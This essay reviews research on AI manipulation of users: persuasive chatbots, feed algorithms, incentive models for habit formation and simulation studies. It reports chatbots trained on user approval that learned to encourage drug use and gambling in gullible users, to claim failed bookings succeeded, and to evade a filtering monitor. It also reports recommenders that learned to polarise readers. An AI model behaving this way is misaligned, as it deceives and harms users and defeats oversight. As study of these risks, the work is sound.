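Only 22.3 per cent of people who talked to the persuading chatbot without labels noticed any steering. About 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it became less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books far more often than they did from the search page.

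The experiment also gives some idea of whether people minded. Participants could give up their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. So the people the chatbot had persuaded seemed to value their books about as much as everyone else did. The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, which means roughly one in seven of the persuaded people who had kept their book now gave it up. In the search group, the share fell by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points.

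If manipulation means covert influence that people would not welcome on reflection, the unlabelled chatbot probably manipulated some of these people and only persuaded others. The $1 test separates the two groups crudely, because someone might resent being steered and still prefer a novel to a dollar.

The experiment shows what current models can do when told to promote a product, but not whether a model would learn to do this from a reward for sales, without the instruction. The choice was also easy to influence, because people had come for a recommendation and many probably had no strong preference among several similar novels. The same chatbot might be much less persuasive about a mortgage. Users can also defend themselves fairly easily. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request from the user was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table gives every product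 the same columns, which leaves less room to undersell the alternatives.

### Does personal data make persuasion stronger?

People usually have firmer views about politics than about which novel to read next. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

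The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by almost 12 points. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a 200-word message from the same model. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Personal information made AI models only slightly more persuasive in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, whereas the advertising story suggests that a system becomes persuasive by learning a great deal about each person. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over just telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also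 made their claims less accurate.

Training for persuasion also helped. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This closely resembles the search Christiano imagined for whatever would get Bob to vote for Alice. The method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models, and it made a small one that can run on a laptop as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o. For the models that companies had already trained extensively, the gain was only about 0.6 points.

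So the fourth step seems to depend less on the third than the story implies. Much of the system's power to change minds may come from arguments that work on nearly everybody, which it can use without knowing personal details such as a woman's bedtime. But an advertising platform may hold years of someone's searches and purchases, which could reveal more than the experiment's nine facts and a paragraph. Personal data may also help less with political arguments than with product recommendations, because knowing that someone loves detective novels makes it much easier to sell her a book. In the book experiment, participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book after conversations that described the sponsored books in a more personalised way.

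The newest models in the political experiment were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are now well out of date. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute would add about 3 points. By that estimate, current models would be somewhat more persuasive, but not irresistible.

### Ordinary advertisements do much less

Most online advertisements can't hold a conversation, so the search page in Salvi and colleagues' experiment is the closest comparison with ordinary paid placement. It put sponsored books at the top, and 22.4 per cent of people chose one, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. The true figure could plausibly be from 18 to 27 per cent, so the placement may have had no effect. Many real advertisements are better matched to the people who see them, but they also carry a label, which the sponsored books did not.

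An advertisement doesn't need to influence many people to be profitable. In the earlier example, the shoe shop paid $2,000 for a million impressions on websites with real readers and sold 50 pairs of shoes. Even if the advertisement caused all of those sales, it changed what somebody bought only once in 20,000 impressions. The shop makes $60 of profit on each pair, so the advertisement needs to cause 34 sales, or about one in 29,000 impressions, to earn more than it cost.

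Effects this small are also hard to measure. Suppose the shop shows its advertisement to a million people and withholds it from another million. It sells 50 pairs to the first group and 40 to the second. The advertisement may have caused the 10 extra sales, but sales vary by chance, and a difference of about 10 would be unsurprising even if the advertisement did nothing. If the true effect were this size, the shop would need about 7 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Many advertisers therefore don't know how much their advertisements change people's behaviour, and software that learns only from which displays were followed by a sale doesn't measure it either.

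This weakens the fourth step for most advertising so far. A system that only chooses which banner fills an ad slot has very little power over anyone, but it has more if it also runs the feed around the ad or the chatbot beside it.

### Do feeds make people more extreme and more predictable?

Several research groups have run experiments on real users since Russell claimed that feeds make people more extreme and so easier to predict. The results support only parts of his claim.

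The largest set includes the Facebook and Instagram experiments that Milli and colleagues cited for finding no effect on polarisation. Researchers ran them during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments, one that showed people less from politically like-minded sources and another that showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither made people's opinions less polarised.

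But switching an algorithm off may not undo what it did while it was on. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on current issues. For example, 25.2 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

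Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain part of this difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. The activists' posts then appeared in those users' chronological feeds too, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed them. Another possible explanation is that the minority who had chosen the chronological feed were different sorts of people and so reacted differently.

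This experiment supports the idea that a feed can change opinions, but gives little support to the idea that a feed makes people extreme. Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or on *affective polarisation*, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. Russell's mechanism should push people on the left further left and people on the right further right, but on X the average shift was to the right. It came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

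Other experiments show that the content of a feed can affect hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, built a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. For a week, it showed some of them fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others more. Those who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

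*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a field experiment by Levy (2021) in which the news that an algorithm let through also influenced affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike those on the opposing political side.

It is less clear that a system would gain anything by making people hostile. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, reposts or likes in either direction. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings in a large field experiment and found it possible to reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. But the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found that ranking for engagement favoured angry and partisan posts. A ranking system could therefore spread hostility because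 hostile posts attract replies, without gaining anything from making its users hostile.

None of these experiments measured whether people became more predictable, which is the central part of Russell's argument. A platform could test this by randomly assigning people to either a click-maximising feed or a different one for several months, then showing everyone the same posts and checking whose clicks its software predicted best. If people from the click-maximising feed were easier to predict, that would be evidence for his mechanism. Without such a test, his claim that feeds were already making people more predictable goes beyond the evidence, though his weaker claim that feeds can influence opinions has gained support since he wrote.

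### One choice or a lasting preference

These experiments measured different kinds of change, and the advertising scenario depends on the most durable kind, a preference shift. If a chatbot persuades a reader to choose one detective novel, it has changed a choice. If she now thinks detective novels are better than she used to, it has changed an opinion. If she prefers them for years to the history books she used to read, it has caused a preference shift.

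In the book experiment, participants who had talked to a chatbot were no more confident than the search group that the book they chose suited them, and no more likely to say they would read it in the following month. The political conversations changed opinions, and a substantial part of the change lasted a month, but the researchers did not test whether people's underlying values had changed. On X, the anger and sadness caused by hostile posts seem to have faded quickly, while opinions on current issues shifted over seven weeks and party loyalties did not change. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows.

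Some lasting changes in behaviour don't involve a new preference. Someone who follows ten activists on X will keep seeing their posts until she unfollows them, even if her tastes haven't changed. The difference wouldn't affect an advertising system's objective as long as she kept scrolling. Her friends might care a great deal, because she could unfollow the accounts in a minute but might not want to reverse a change in her preferences.

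The fourth step imagines people spending extra hours on their phones. The closest evidence for this is that people who switched to X's algorithm were 5 percentage points less likely to cut back on using the site. The algorithm may have made them want to use X more, or it may only have found them better posts. To find out which, researchers would have to remove the algorithm and see whether the extra use continued.

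## When does it pay such a system to change people rather than serve them?

Forming a habit takes time, and the posts that build one may appeal to a user less at first than the posts she already likes. By showing them, a system that maximises impressions may lose some impressions now but gain more later. Whether this raises the total it is maximising depends mainly on how far ahead the system's objective extends and on whether the user stays.

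Suppose the system runs a woman's video app, and its objective covers the next *H* days, so that *H* is its horizon. On day *t* she is in some state *s*ₜ, which includes her habits, moods and opinions. The system shows her posts *a*ₜ, and she sees *I*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) advertisements. The system maximises the expected value of this sum:

Total impressions = *I*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *I*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … and so on up to day *H*

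Her state tomorrow depends on her state today and on what the system shows her, so today's posts affect every later term in the sum. The system may therefore score higher overall by choosing posts that do worse today than by choosing the best posts for each day separately.

### Five bad days

In an invented example, the system can choose between two policies. It can show the woman posts she likes, and she sees 10 advertisements a day. Or it can show her posts that build a habit, such as serials that break off at bedtime. She doesn't much care for these at first and sees only 6 advertisements a day for five days, but once the habit takes hold she sees 30 a day.

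Over *H* days, the posts she likes bring in 10*H* impressions. If *H* is at least 5, the habit-forming posts bring in 5 × 6 + 30(*H* − 5) = 30*H* − 120.

| Horizon | Posts she likes | Habit-forming posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 6 |
| 5 days | 50 | 30 |
| 6 days | 60 | 60 |
| 7 days | 70 | 90 |
| 30 days | 300 | 780 |

The two policies tie at six days, and beyond that the system gets more impressions by changing her. Lengthening the period over which the system adds up impressions is therefore enough to make it form habits in her, even if the company never asks it to.

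A system with a short horizon has no reason to create the habit, but it can still gain by exploiting one that already exists. If the woman has the habit when she installs the app, and the serials bring in 30 impressions a day while her old favourites bring in 10, a system that counts only today's impressions will show her the serials.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same structure. A system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure at −100, but once he has changed he rates each further one at +100. The system breaks even after two exposures and is ahead after three, although only the first score comes from Bob as he was before the change. Impression counts work the same way, since the woman's 30 advertisements a day count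 in full even if the idea would have appalled her on day 1.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues also proved a more general result for a person with two possible states. The system can move him from the first to the second with certainty, and he can't go back. If the best average score per step is even slightly higher in the second state, a system with a long enough horizon must move him to get the highest total score. Any score it loses by moving him is lost only once, while the gain continues at each later step and eventually outweighs the loss.

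### If she can leave

Suppose there is a chance *q* that the habit-forming posts lead the woman to delete the app for good after day 5. Over 30 days, they bring in 30 impressions up to that point and an average of 750 × (1 − *q*) afterwards. The total is more than the 300 from posts she likes as long as *q* is below 0.64. The system could lose 60 of every 100 users this way and still collect more impressions than if it had shown them all posts they liked.

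A longer horizon raises that limit on the share of users the system can lose, but never above two-thirds. A user with the habit sees three times as many advertisements as one without it, so the system has to keep at least one user in three to show as many advertisements as before.

Anything that makes the app harder to leave lowers *q* and so strengthens the incentive to change people. This is called lock-in, and it may have nothing to do with the posts. If the woman's friends arrange their weekends on the app, she may stay even though she has noticed what it is doing to her evenings. The company could then use policies that would drive its users away if the app were easy to leave.

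The result changes if she might leave on any day instead of having only one chance to leave. If, once the habit has formed, there is a 5 per cent chance at the end of each day that she never comes back, she stays for 20 more days on average and sees about 600 more advertisements, however long the horizon. The posts she likes bring in 10 impressions a day indefinitely, assuming they never drive her away. With these numbers, the habit-forming posts bring in more impressions over horizons of 7 to 59 days, and the posts she likes bring in more from 60 days onwards.

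Real users also leave apps that treat them well. Since the habit triples her daily impressions, a system planning over a very long horizon would favour pleasing users only if those shown habit-forming posts left more than about three times as fast as those shown pleasant ones.

### When a longer horizon protects users

Clickbait is the standard case in which looking further ahead helps users. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes people trust the next headline less. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that a system which counts only the next step keeps choosing clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But in their earlier paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with enough time to learn that clickbait backfires also has enough time to shift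 users gradually.

Google found a similar effect in its search advertisements. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) tested whether poor advertisements teach people to ignore advertisements in general. They showed two groups different advertisements, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any difference in clicks during the second period had to come from how the first had changed people. The effects were strong on smartphones, and over two years Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. The researchers report that this was good for both users and the business.

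The advertising maximiser might not make the same decision. Google's search advertisers generally pay by the click, so Google loses money when people stop looking at advertisements. An impression counts whether or not anyone looks, so a system that maximised impressions would have no reason to avoid this kind of blindness unless it also made people use the search engine less.

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app that chooses what content to show a user. Each piece of content brings in some revenue and gives her a good or bad experience. The more satisfied she is with her experiences overall, the more likely she is to keep using the app. Once she stops, the app can't show her anything, so it can't earn from her or win her back with better content. The app can therefore earn the most over time by choosing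 content that earns less today but keeps her satisfied.

The model also includes *friction*, which measures how much less likely someone is to use the app if she has already stopped. More friction reduces the app's revenue, but it can also lead people to use the app more, because the app has more to lose by disappointing them and may respond with better content. If people who leave tend to end up on a more addictive app, few of them return. In this model, an addictive competitor can therefore increase friction and give an app a reason to treat its own users better.

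How much this protects users depends on how readily they leave, and the best evidence suggests that they put up with a lot. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on nearly 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned some listeners to one of nine advertising schedules and left a large control group on the usual one. Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by about 2 per cent in the final month. Most of the drop came from people listening on fewer days or giving up altogether, rather than listening for less time on the days they tuned in.

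People reacted slowly. At first, a 1 per cent increase in advertisements reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent. The effect grew for a year or more, then levelled off at about 0.07 per cent. A company that ran the test for a month or two could have underestimated the damage by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, the effect on listening also took over a year to stabilise.

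Even in the long run, extra advertisements reduce listening far too little to restrain a system that maximises impressions. Adding 1 per cent more advertisements an hour would reduce total impressions only if it cut listening by about 1 per cent, roughly fourteen times the effect Goli and colleagues measured. The group with the most advertisements heard 5.0 an hour, compared with 3.6 in the control group, and listened for about 3 per cent fewer hours in the final month, which works out at roughly a third more advertisements heard.

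Pandora had a reason to be more careful than this, because it sold its advertising under contracts and couldn't always fill the extra slots. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen at much higher levels of advertising. Listening fell in a straight line over the range Pandora tested, and extending that line would put the best schedule at about 26 advertisements an hour. But no group heard more than about 5, so this is the sort of extrapolation that goes wrong in extremal Goodhart.

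Facebook's users also seem to tolerate advertisements. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,810 people who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82 per cent of the advertisements increased time on Facebook by only 6 per cent. In another version, the extension replaced targeted advertisements with untargeted ones, and long-run engagement fell. So Facebook gains something by showing people advertisements that suit them, but little by showing fewer.

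These experiments tested people's tolerance of advertisements, which are easy to notice and annoy most people. A habit or a gradual change of opinion is harder to notice, and the person may come to approve of it. The threat of losing users could therefore restrain a system even less when it changes people than when it interrupts their music.

### Drawing the incentive

The examples so far depend on particular numbers, but researchers can also look for an incentive before they have any, using the causal influence diagrams introduced with the shoe advertisement. In these diagrams, squares represent the system's decisions, circles represent relevant facts about the world, and diamonds represent whatever the system optimises. Arrows show effects, except that an arrow from a fact to a decision means the system knows that fact when it decides.

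*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and co-authors, includes a simple diagram of how the choice of posts to show a user affects the number of clicks. Posts can affect clicks directly, because people click on what already interests them. They can also influence the user's opinions, which then influence what she clicks on.

The second route can give the system an *instrumental control incentive* on her opinions, meaning that it can influence its score by influencing them. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe such an incentive as covering things a system is both able and willing to control. In their example, Mr Jones is deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. He wants green grass, so he would be glad to control the weather, but the sprinkler doesn't affect it. He therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the grass but not on the weather.

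To define the incentive precisely, Everitt and colleagues imagine splitting the system's decision into two copies. One copy affects only how the woman's opinions develop, and the other does everything else, including putting posts on her screen. Suppose the second copy shows her cookery videos, while the first changes her opinions as if she had spent the week watching angry political videos. If changing the first copy alone changes how many clicks the system gets, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

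The system can have an incentive to change her opinions only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision to the score that passes through those opinions. If there is such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. A diagram can therefore rule the incentive out, but it can't show how strong it is or in which direction the system would gain by pushing her.

A feed that runs for months is more complicated than a single choice of posts. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) drew a diagram with many steps and argued that it must keep people's interests separate from their recorded clicks. In their example, Alice and Bob are students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's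 records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. In the diagram, today's recommendation can change someone's hidden interests, which affect how she responds to later recommendations and so how much reward the system receives.

For an advertising system, three conditions have to hold before the incentive can exist:

- **The objective counts what she does after she has changed.** Software that only tries to get a click on the current page has no reason to care what she will be like next month. "After" can mean a few seconds later, though, as when a frightening headline alarms her into clicking.
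- **The system can affect her state.** Software that orders her whole feed has far more scope for this than software that fills a banner.
- **Her state affects the score.** If the company earned a fixed monthly fee for each screen, regardless of use, making her spend longer on the app would add nothing to a score based on those fees.

The second condition is a matter of degree. The essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* discusses *performative power*, a measure of how far a firm can use an algorithmic system to change its users. A firm with little of this power does best by predicting what people will do anyway, while a firm with more can also steer them towards behaviour that suits it.

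An app can meet these conditions without manipulation, by pleasing its users so that they come back. The system also doesn't have to make people more predictable, although Russell supposed it did. A commenter on the same essay points out that a system could gain by making someone's preferences less predictable, if almost anything it then did earned a higher reward. For example, the woman with the serial habit might watch at less regular hours than before and still see three times as many advertisements.

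It can also be hard to tell whether the first condition holds. Suppose engineers train one model to predict how many advertisements a user will see over the next year, and a second to choose whichever post gets the highest prediction. The second model makes one choice at a time, so it appears to have a very short horizon, but its score is a prediction about the whole year. Everitt and colleagues describe a common training method with this structure, in which one part of the system (the critic) scores the actions of another (the actor). The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward, even though the standard diagram shows no such incentive.

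### From an incentive to a learned strategy

Training may never find the best available policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans call manipulation of this kind "learnable" when the system has something to gain by changing the user's interests. They say that a system "exploits" it when its learned behaviour differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Manipulation must be learnable for a system to exploit it, but the system may not exploit it even then. Researchers can simulate both worlds, but a real platform can observe only the one where recommendations can affect preferences.

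A system can also influence people without any incentive to do so. The commenter on performative power distinguishes influence that a system has learned to use from influence that is a side effect. For example, recommenders that optimise only for the next click often seem to make people's viewing more alike, though nothing in their objective rewards this. So evidence that a feed has changed people doesn't establish that the system learned to change them.

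One reason training might miss a profitable strategy is that the strategy's first steps look bad. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) compared tasks on which deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, succeeded with tasks on which it failed. Training tended to succeed when the best action for an expert was also the action with the best average result if every later choice was made at random, and it tended to fail when the two actions differed.

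The habit example can fall on either side of this line. Suppose a new user forms the habit only if the system shows her habit-forming posts on all of her first five days, and that she then sees 30 advertisements a day whatever it shows her. If there are only two kinds of post, a system that starts with the habit-forming kind and then chooses at random each day has a 1 in 16 chance of forming the habit. Over 30 days, she would see about 30 more advertisements on average than if the system had started with a post she likes, so it would probably learn the habit-forming strategy in training.

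Now suppose there are ten kinds of post and only one builds the habit. The chance of completing the five days by luck falls to 1 in 10,000, and starting with a habit-forming post reduces impressions by about 4 on average. Training would probably settle on posts she likes, which produce 300 impressions, although the habit-forming policy would still produce 780.

Lucky discoveries are more likely when an app has many users. If an app with 100 million new users chose among the ten kinds at random, about 1,000 people would happen to get five habit-forming days in a row. But the company would still have to connect their later behaviour with what it had shown them in the first week. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that this is difficult because return visits are rare and delayed, and any one recommendation is only partly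 responsible for them. Among people who had used a service on no more than one day a week for two weeks, the researchers found that only about 4 per cent went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

Engineers can get around the delay by rewarding something that happens sooner and predicts return visits, such as saving a post. The system then learns to do whatever increases saving, which may or may not include building a habit. Choosing this substitute is also difficult. Several of the simpler signals in the study went from predicting more use to predicting less, or the reverse, once the researchers accounted for how much content people had seen.

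A system that can already predict how people behave would rely less on luck. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about cliffhangers and bedtime, and could try the serials in the first week because it predicted they would work. The comparison of easy and hard tasks also suggests this, since its measure of difficulty also predicted how training changes when a system starts with a pre-trained policy instead of random choices.

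## Have systems trained on clicks, sales or approval learned to manipulate?

Several research groups have trained software on rewards such as clicks, sales or approval, without telling it to deceive or manipulate anyone, and studied what it learned. They used simulated people, partly because it would be unethical to train a system on real users until it harmed them. The assumptions built into those simulated people therefore matter as much as the software's behaviour towards them.

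### Selection can look further ahead than the software

A company can reward long-term influence even if its software never plans beyond the current day. Suppose the company behind the video app runs twenty versions of its ranking software, each with its own users, and each version is designed only to maximise that day's impressions. One version has a fault that makes it overrate serials. As in the earlier example, it falls behind for five days, but by day 30 its users have formed the habit and it has collected 780 impressions per user, compared with 300 for the others. If the company then replaces its worst versions with copies of the best one, the fault spreads to more users.

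Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of loop using *population-based training*, in which many copies of a program learn side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

Their simplest test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. The table gives its score for each round.

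| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, so a program that counts only that round should always defect. It will then score −0.5 every round, whereas a program that always cooperates scores 0. Cooperating is like showing the woman serials, since it gives up some reward now for a larger one later. The researchers wanted the programs to defect, because that would mean the programs were not giving up immediate reward to change their surroundings.

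Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Under population-based training, large populations often cooperated, even though each program's reward and one-round horizon were unchanged. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made cooperation more likely. A cooperator that switched to defecting gained half a point for one round, then fell to −0.5, below the programs still cooperating. Krueger and colleagues also tried a different outer loop, which adjusted the programs to raise their total reward over several rounds, and it had the same effect.

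Some programs cooperated even without an outer loop. In one version of the experiment, a program kept a running average of what each move had earned. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative rounds followed other cooperative rounds, which made cooperating look better than it was. The program mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a favourable start and one invented memory of defecting. This makes the result weaker than the one about selection.

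Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the programs through copies of the game so that each faces the results of another's moves. A cooperator then passes its extra point to a rival, and selection stops favouring it. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though it still reached 20 per cent in one case with only ten programs and selection after every round. The video company could do something similar by moving its versions to different users every few days. The faulty version would take the loss from forming the habit, and another version would get the extra impressions.

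The researchers then built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Twenty recommenders learned to predict which article a reader would click, and selection favoured the most accurate. The researchers programmed the simulation so that showing readers an article always increased their interest in that type, and readers used the service more when the top article interested them.

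With selection, accuracy improved faster, but the readership and its interests also changed faster. More accurate recommenders might change readers more with or without selection, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with selection had changed readers more. This is close to Russell's suggestion that an algorithm can do better by making people easier to predict, though here part of the gain can come from driving away unpredictable readers. The readership typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

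The result held only when the reader types started out roughly equal in number and the readership changed faster than individual interests did. Context swapping didn't work here. The researchers think it failed because the readerships of the twenty copies of the service diverged, so a recommender suited to one was badly suited to the next. The same difficulty could arise on a real app, where groups of users also differ.

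### Polarising readers to earn clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that was itself rewarded over a long horizon. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated reader, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned one point per click. A strongly left-wing reader started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. The recommender's input included what it had shown her and what she had clicked, but not these probabilities.

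The researchers also wrote a rule for how posts change readers. Each right-wing post shown to a left-wing reader multiplied her chance of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, though that chance was capped at 75 per cent. Right-wing readers reacted to left-wing posts in the same way. The rule drew on research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan, but Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the rule as greatly simplified.

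Suppose the factor is 1.1. By showing the left-wing reader a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one, the recommender loses 0.3 clicks on average but raises her chance of clicking each later left-wing post by 4 percentage points. The right-wing post therefore increases the expected total clicks if at least eight left-wing posts follow it, which can happen early in the session but not near the end.

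The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total immediate and future reward from each possible choice in each situation. It learned to divide the session into three phases. For roughly the first quarter, it showed a left-wing reader mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what she liked. In the second quarter, it showed her mainly right-wing posts, even though she rarely clicked them. For the rest of the session, it showed her mainly left-wing posts, which she now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. The rule had no effect on centrists, and the recommender mostly showed them the centrist posts they preferred. The same phases appeared with four readers who were not part of its training.

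If posts had no effect on opinions, a recommender that had identified a left-wing reader would gain nothing by filling a quarter of the session with posts she rarely clicks. The fact that it did so is good evidence that it was exploiting its influence over readers in the sense Kasirzadeh and Evans defined.

The recommender's three-phase strategy earned surprisingly few extra clicks. A crude policy that chose at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number. The random phase would include about three opposing posts on average, so the crude policy also polarised people, but by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their recommender several times, and it settled on the three-phase strategy each time.

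The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning because, given enough training, it is guaranteed to approach the best strategy. Large platforms have to use versions with neural networks, which don't have that guarantee, so a real recommender might miss this strategy.

In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) followed up this work by deliberately giving recommenders incentives to manipulate simulated users. The study is relevant to what a platform with political aims might do, rather than to what a system might learn from clicks alone.

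### Chatbots that single out people they can game

Developers may also be tempted to train on approval, because users provide it free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began with Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models, playing users, talked to it and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

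| Setting | What the researchers built in | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Users want to give in to a harmful habit and approve of encouragement | Encourage gambling, drug use, theft or violence |
| Ticket booking | The booking tool always fails, and users can't see the error | Say the booking succeeded, or talk users out of it |
| Advice | Users who try something risky have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings | Leave out the dangers |
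| Politics | Users like agreement | Agree with them, however extreme their views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every case, apart from some of the advice conversations, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training. The same happened with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Many real people would be angry with a therapist who encouraged them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues mixed users who rewarded such encouragement, whom they called gameable, with others who rewarded good advice. The chatbot received notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else.

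In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking a little to get through the week. A version trained with 10 per cent gameable users told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. But when the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it warned him about relapsing and offered to help him find other ways to cope.

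This suggests a different use for personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues tested using such data to make arguments more persuasive, but here the chatbot used them to select which users to mislead. An advertising system could do the same without improving any advertisement, if it learned which few users would respond to a harmful one.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, in one case as three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The problem had barely shown up on those tests before. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot had scored the same as the original, probably because the tests contained none of the cues that set off its harmful behaviour.

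The other remedy used a second language model to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from booking at all, which also let it avoid reporting the error. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left.

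The conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot had little time to change what users wanted. It mostly took advantage of what they already approved of, which Williams and colleagues call *feedback gaming* to distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to a person's preferences. They also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would learn to build a habit in users over weeks.

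### Selling by stretching the truth

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied tasks closer to advertising. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

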